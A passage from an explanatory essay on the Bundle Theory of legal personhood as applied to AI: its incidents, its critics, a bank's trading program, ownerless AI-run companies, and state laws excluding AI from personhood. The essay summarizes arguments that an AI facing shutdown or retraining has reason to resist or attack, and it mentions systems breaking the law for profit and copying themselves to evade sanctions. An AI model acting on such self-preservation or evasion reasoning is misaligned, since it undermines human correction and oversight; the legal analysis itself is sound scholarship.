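In a sense, this limit reintroduces a necessary condition into a theory that was supposed to have none, because an entity with neither ability cannot be a legal person. But an entity needs only one of the two. An infant qualifies because it can have claim-rights, and an unfeeling machine might qualify because it can act. The limit also concerns which entities can be legal persons, while the cluster describes what legal personhood consists of. Kurki can therefore say without contradiction that no single incident is necessary, even though an entity must have one of the two abilities before it can have any incidents.

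### How many incidents are enough?

Kurki doesn't say how many incidents make something a legal person. According to Folková, he instead treats the incidents as a functional whole, because they serve their purpose in Western societies only in combination. For example, an infant benefits little from owning property if nobody can sue a thief on the infant's behalf, or from a right to sue if there is nothing to protect.

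The reply explains well why the incidents usually occur together, but it does not supply a threshold. Fasel (2021), in *Shaving Ockham*, also objects that Kurki never says what function legal personhood serves. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, similarly complains that the book does not explain what we need the concept for. Without an agreed function, it is hard to tell whether a particular handful of incidents is enough to perform it.

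The missing threshold matters less than it seems, because a court can decide whether an entity can own a house without deciding whether it is a person overall. It does matter when a statute gives something to every "person" without defining the term, since a judge must then decide who is included.

Hermansson objects that some incidents are necessary. If legal personhood is a cluster, a legal person could lack standing, special rights or the capacity to own property. But Hermansson finds no clear example in existing law. Courts in Argentina and Ecuador have recognised apes and monkeys as "subjects of law", which may not be the same as being persons. Even rivers that legislatures have declared persons can own property and sue through their guardians.

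Kurki could answer that such a person might exist in future, and his book describes animals with strong protections and some standing but no property. Hermansson replies that a theory should not obscure how the law works now for the sake of hypothetical cases, and that rights which nobody could enforce would be pointless. He also argues that if no incident is necessary, we can't infer anything definite about an entity's legal position from its personhood. He therefore proposes that every legal person has a core of incidents, which consists of owning and trading property, being liable for broken agreements and damage, and being able to defend these positions in court. Around this core is a cluster of optional incidents, including criminal responsibility and protection of life.

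Hermansson's account fits present law better, but the fact that all existing legal persons have an incident does not show that every possible legal person must have it. The animals in Kurki's example would have far more legal protection than any pet has now, and their lack of property seems a poor reason to deny that they are persons. The same would be true of a sentient robot that nobody could own or destroy but that had no use for money. Hermansson's case is stronger for standing, because strong protections would be of little use if no court could enforce them for the robot's benefit.

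### A simpler alternative

Fasel argues that the view Kurki criticizes is too easy to refute. Steven Wise and Gary Francione, two leading advocates of animal rights, accept that animals already have some weak legal rights. On Fasel's reading, they connect personhood with fundamental rights, which are hard to override and can be enforced in court by the holder or a representative. This would explain why infants are persons while animals and slaves are not, without a long list of incidents. Fasel argues that companies also fit, because many legal systems give them some fundamental rights, such as the right to property.

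Kurki's 2023 book acknowledges that this proposal would keep the simplicity of the Orthodox View. It also offers a compromise, in which anything with a right or duty is a "legal subject" but only something with a substantial bundle is a legal person. The robots covered by the Robot Welfare Act would then be legal subjects. Fasel points out that this distinction may be awkward in practice because lawyers in many European countries use the two terms interchangeably.

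Fasel's simpler view has a larger gap when applied to AI. He deliberately sets duties aside, which is reasonable in a debate about animals. But people also propose legal personhood for AI systems so that the systems can make contracts or be held liable for damage, and a theory based only on fundamental rights does not address those proposals. The Bundle Theory covers them because it includes legal competence and onerous personhood.

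Fasel also suggests that there may be several kinds of legal personhood, related only by family resemblance, rather than one bundle. In 2013 an Oregon court treated a horse as a "person" under a rule that lets police enter property in an emergency. In 2020 Switzerland's highest court considered a citizens' initiative to give primates fundamental rights. It held that the Civil Code's definition of a person does not apply throughout Swiss law, so public law could give rights to primates. Kurki would say that the horse was a person for one limited purpose, and Fasel would say that it had one kind of personhood. The two descriptions seem to have the same legal consequences.

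### The moral premise

Folková criticizes Kurki's limit on who can be a person. She considers the analysis of the incidents rigorous, but points out that the limit depends on a moral judgment about what has ultimate value, and that Kurki makes this judgment from an individualistic Western point of view. New Zealand's act describes the river as an indivisible living whole. Someone who accepts that description will see no reason to separate the sentient beings who depend on the river from the river itself.

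Kurki largely accepts the point. He agrees that his criteria are partly ethical, and that it would probably make sense to treat the river as a person if the beliefs behind the act were true. He denies only that a statute can make them true. Siltala suggests that a legal system could appoint a priest to express the will of a sacred rock. Kurki replies that lawyers might have to assume the rock has a will to describe the priest's duties, but an outside observer who doesn't believe this can say the rock is not a legal person.

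Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, presents a rival view in which the entity's nature is secondary, because legal personhood is a status that carries certain powers and duties. This view is closer to how a court would handle the matter. A New Zealand judge has to apply the act whether the river is a legal person or only the name of a platform. If a legislature declared an unfeeling AI system a person and appointed guardians for it, the guardians could sue and hold money in its name even if Kurki is right that the system itself would not be the person.

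## Which incidents could be given to an AI system

A legislature could change the legal position of AI systems one incident at a time. Which incidents it should choose depends on its purpose. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki distinguishes three contexts in which the question comes up.

In the ultimate-value context, people ask whether an AI system matters for its own sake. Fundamental protections are especially important here, though any other incident could be relevant. In the responsibility context, people ask whether a system could be held responsible for harm it causes, which calls for onerous legal personhood. In the commercial context, they ask whether it could buy and sell, which calls for special rights, ownership of property and legal competence. The contexts overlap only partly, since a trading program might need a bank account without having any feelings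 that need protection.

Kurki gives three reasons why programming AI systems to obey the law may not remove the need to hold them responsible. A programmer could build a system that treats fines as a cost of business, and it might engage in insider trading if it calculated that the expected profit exceeded the expected penalty. Breaking a contract can also be better for everyone, as when a hotel moves a family of four across the road at a discount so that a party of twelve can stay together. Finally, a system could be mistaken about the law. Kurki adds that the threat of being disabled could deter even a system with no self-interest, because it could not pursue its goals once disabled. The idea of punishing an AI system therefore makes sense, but the threat would work only on systems that predict sanctions and take them into account. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026)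 points out that we don't yet know when legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour.

### A bank's trading program

Kurki uses two scales to describe what an AI system in business could be in law, instead of the three options lawyers often give, which are tool, representative and legal person. Separateness is how far the law keeps the property and debts that a system controls apart from its owner's. Independency is how far the system can use legal competences, such as making contracts, without supervision. A teenager's savings can be fully separate from her father's money even though he supervises how she spends them.

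In his 2023 book, Kurki added a third scale, independency of responsibility, which concerns whether the system or someone else answers for its wrongs. Responsibility needs its own scale because someone can be held legally responsible without having legal competence, as American slaves were.

Suppose a bank uses a program to trade shares. The first three columns of the table follow Kurki's 2019 account, and the last column adds who would bear the loss from a bad trade.

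| Arrangement | Separateness | Independency | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | none | none: every trade counts as the bank's own | the bank |
| Representative | none or partial | limited: the bank is not always bound | the bank, if the program stayed within its authority |
| Subsidiary that the bank can close | partial | limited or full, depending on whether anyone can cancel trades | the subsidiary, up to what it owns |
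| Company without members | total | full | the company, up to what it owns |

A bank might prefer the second arrangement to the first if the program sometimes misjudged which contracts the bank would accept, because the bank could then get out of a contract that the program had no authority to make. The other party might want compensation from the program itself, but the program could pay only if it could own property.

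The third arrangement resembles the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to do business with. Creditors could make the owner pay the slave's debts, but only up to the value of the fund, and the owner could take the fund back at any time. Kurki likewise regards the subsidiary as an extension of the bank's legal personhood. On the Orthodox View, the program would already be a person, because it would have duties of its own and could decide whether to waive a debt. Kurki objects that the bank still owns the whole arrangement and can end it.

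The fourth arrangement comes from the American law professor Shawn Bayern. A contract can give legal effect to the result of almost any process, such as the temperature on a certain day. Bayern argues that a company's founding agreement could therefore commit it to do whatever an AI system decides. The only founder then leaves, and the company has no members. Under a model statute for American companies, a company that has had no members for ninety days must normally close, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the founding agreement can set aside. On that reading, the company could continue indefinitely without members.

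Bayern's reading is disputed. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that the statutes don't allow permanent companies without members. The ninety days exist for cases such as the death of a sole owner, so a court might well doubt that a founder could use them to leave a company permanently without an owner. Kurki takes no position on the law and treats the case as a thought experiment. He thinks that if the arrangement worked, the AI system would be a legal person, because nobody could take the company away from it. A slave who gained permanent control of a company this way would also have become a person, though an unusual one who could not marry.

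Permanent control is a sensible place to draw the line, but the system would not gain it just because the founder left the company. A founder who still owned the servers could switch the system off, so the company would also need to own the software and machines, or at least have secure contracts for them.

### Claim-rights without feelings

If Elisabeth owes this company $5,000, someone must have the right to the money. This is awkward for Kurki, who normally says that only beings of ultimate value and certain human groups can hold claim-rights. The company has no human members, and its AI system may feel nothing.

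Kurki answers that the system can hold the right as an administrator. Suppose a foundation exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about manuscripts, but while in office each has an interest in being able to do the job. An AI system that took over from them would have the same interest. If the foundation later replaced the system with a newer one, the rights would pass to the new system, because they come from a project that human beings considered worthwhile and are held by whoever runs it.

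But a programming error might lead the system to abandon the founder's purpose and pursue something that benefits nobody. Kurki says it would still hold claim-rights as long as the law enforced its contracts, because contractual duties make little sense unless they are owed to someone. He adds that the legal system would probably be making a moral mistake. This is a reasonable description of what courts would do, but it weakens the theory, because the system's rights now rest only on there being nobody else to owe the duty to, and no longer on anyone's ultimate value or on any human project.

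### Rights that need each other

Some incidents are hard to separate from others. A law that made an AI system liable for damages would achieve little if the system could not own property, since it would have nothing to pay with. Insurance, which Solum suggested for the trustee, could cover the damages, but someone else would have to pay the premiums. Criminal responsibility is easier to separate from ownership, because a court could order a system disabled even if it owned nothing.

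A right to make contracts needs even more support from other rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AI systems at least as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. The right to make contracts is central to the proposal, but it would be nearly worthless without the other two. If a system could not own property, anyone could take what it earned. If people could destroy it without legal consequences, they could threaten it into accepting their terms. It would also need fair access to the courts.

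The proposal names only three rights from private law, but in Kurki's terms it would give an AI system most of the bundle, including special rights, property, standing, the capacity to be legally harmed and legal competence. It also restricts ownership of the system, because an owner who could delete it or confiscate its earnings would defeat the proposal's purpose.

Salib and Goldstein aim to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. At present, a company can switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, which gives the system a reason to resist. They model this as a conflict in which each side does best by attacking first. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points, but if only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Contracts give the two sides another option, a series of small trades in which each side earns 3 points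 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Contract rights make peace possible in this model, but each side still has to trust the other. Even with those rights, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 points if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. The model therefore doesn't support their claim that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does.

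The result also depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 points. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The numbers are illustrative, and larger trades would help, but more trades cannot always make up for impatience.

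Humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AI systems become better than them at everything, because a system could still gain by hiring humans for some tasks and using its own resources for more valuable ones. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is not guaranteed.

They reject a simpler proposal, a bare right not to be switched off. They argue it would not reliably prevent conflict, because it benefits AI systems only at humans' expense and humans could not credibly promise to honour it as the systems grew more powerful. Such a right might still be justified if the systems could suffer, but that argument belongs to the ultimate-value context.

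### Systems without owners

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, are more concerned with duties. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns to something it can identify and reach. They acknowledge the resemblance to Kurki's theory but think their bundle is more flexible. A society could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

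Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting courts arrest and sell a ship when its owner is abroad or hiding behind other companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an AI system's money or stop its software from running.

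Owners who deliberately hide are a more serious problem than owners who die, because a dead owner's property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. The comparison with ships is also limited, because a sanctioned AI system might copy itself and obtain new credentials, whereas an arrested ship cannot sail away under another name. Leibo and colleagues propose permanent identifiers and a register of AI systems. The companies that supply the underlying models would refuse to serve any system that had lost its registration. This could work for models that run only on their developers' servers, but it would do much less to stop a system built on a model that anyone can download.

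They use the New Zealand river as an example of the protective side of personhood. A family might spend decades talking to an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and want the law to protect the system from deletion whether or not it felt anything. On Kurki's theory, the protection would presumably belong to the family unless the system had ultimate value. Whether it belonged to the family or the system would matter most if the family decided to delete the system.

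### Who pays for the harm

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for AI systems would be a mistake because the systems would be hard to hold to account. People could use an AI person to shield themselves from liability, and someone whose rights it violated might have no effective remedy.

Choosing incidents one by one answers part of this objection. Suppose a trading program has a fund of $1 million and causes $5 million of damage. If the owner's liability stops at the value of the fund, as it did with the *peculium*, the victims lose $4 million. If the law instead treats the program as a tool and holds its owner responsible for the damage, the victims can claim the full $5 million from the owner. The owner's protection comes from separating the fund from the owner's other assets, so a law could let AI systems sign contracts as representatives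 while keeping their owners fully liable.

Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital *peculium*", which would require AI systems to have registered capital or insurance. This would help victims if it supplemented the owner's liability, but it could hurt them if it replaced that liability. Where nobody can find an owner, a fund of $1 million is better than nothing. But owners would have more reason to disappear if the law let their systems keep operating without them.

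The objection is harder to answer for the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, because these require the system to own property. They could reply that fines can deter a system that has property to lose. But deterrence does not compensate anyone for damage that exceeds the system's assets, so any such scheme would need compulsory insurance, or a human or company that remained liable for the rest. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* points out that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, so making an AI system liable need not release its developer from liability.

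### Laws that name persons and laws that deny them

A law's wording can be a poor guide to the incidents it confers. In Virginia, a delivery robot on a pavement has the "rights and responsibilities" of a pedestrian. But it cannot own anything, sue anyone or pay a fine, so the rule mainly determines how traffic rules apply to the robot and its operator. Saudi Arabia went further in 2017 and announced that a robot called Sophia was a citizen. Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the government never released any documents to support the announcement, and thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

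In the same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for the most sophisticated robots. Kurki records that they would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal mainly concerned one incident, onerous legal personhood, and would have required property or insurance to cover the damage. The Commission never proposed such a status.

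Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and four that had become law by September 2026:

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | defines "person" for interpreting the state's statutes |
| Utah | 2024 | forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
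| Tennessee | 2026 | excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state's code |

In a fifth state, Oklahoma, the House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill had not become law by 21 April, the date of the last action recorded in LegiList's *HB 3546*.

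AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but two of them are definitions of "person" that exclude AI. Liebman explains that North Dakota's original bill would have barred both personhood and "any right personhood entails", and that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. Tennessee's law is also a definition, according to FastDemocracy's summary. An AI system in these states cannot rely on a statute that gives something to every "person", but the legislature could still pass a new law that names AI systems and gives them a particular right or duty.

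Idaho's and Utah's laws actually prohibit legal personhood for AI, but it is unclear how far they reach. Liebman considers three readings based on the Bundle Theory. If the laws ban each incident individually, they conflict with existing protections for animals, because both laws cover animals too. If they ban only having all the incidents at once, they ban very little, because even a child is a person without having them all. If they ban having enough incidents to count as a person, nobody can say how many that is. A judge could not tell, for example, whether a sentient robot could have a right to a power source as long as it owned no property.

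The laws probably do not bar single incidents. North Dakota's abandoned wording shows how a legislature could bar them explicitly. In Utah, the bill's sponsor told the House that it could still enhance the rights of a lake or stream. But Utah's law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of persons, so someone could argue that it forbids granting any one of these. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would leave less doubt because, according to AI Frontiers, they list specific things an AI system could not do, including owning property, holding corporate office and bearing responsibility for harm. Laws like these would rule out most of the partial statuses that scholars have proposed.

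None of the four enacted laws settles whether an AI system may run a company. Idaho's law expressly preserves the personhood of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that the ban on AI personhood conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI systems operate. If Bayern is right about company law, an AI system in Idaho might control property and make contracts through a company, even though the state could not recognise the system itself as a legal person.
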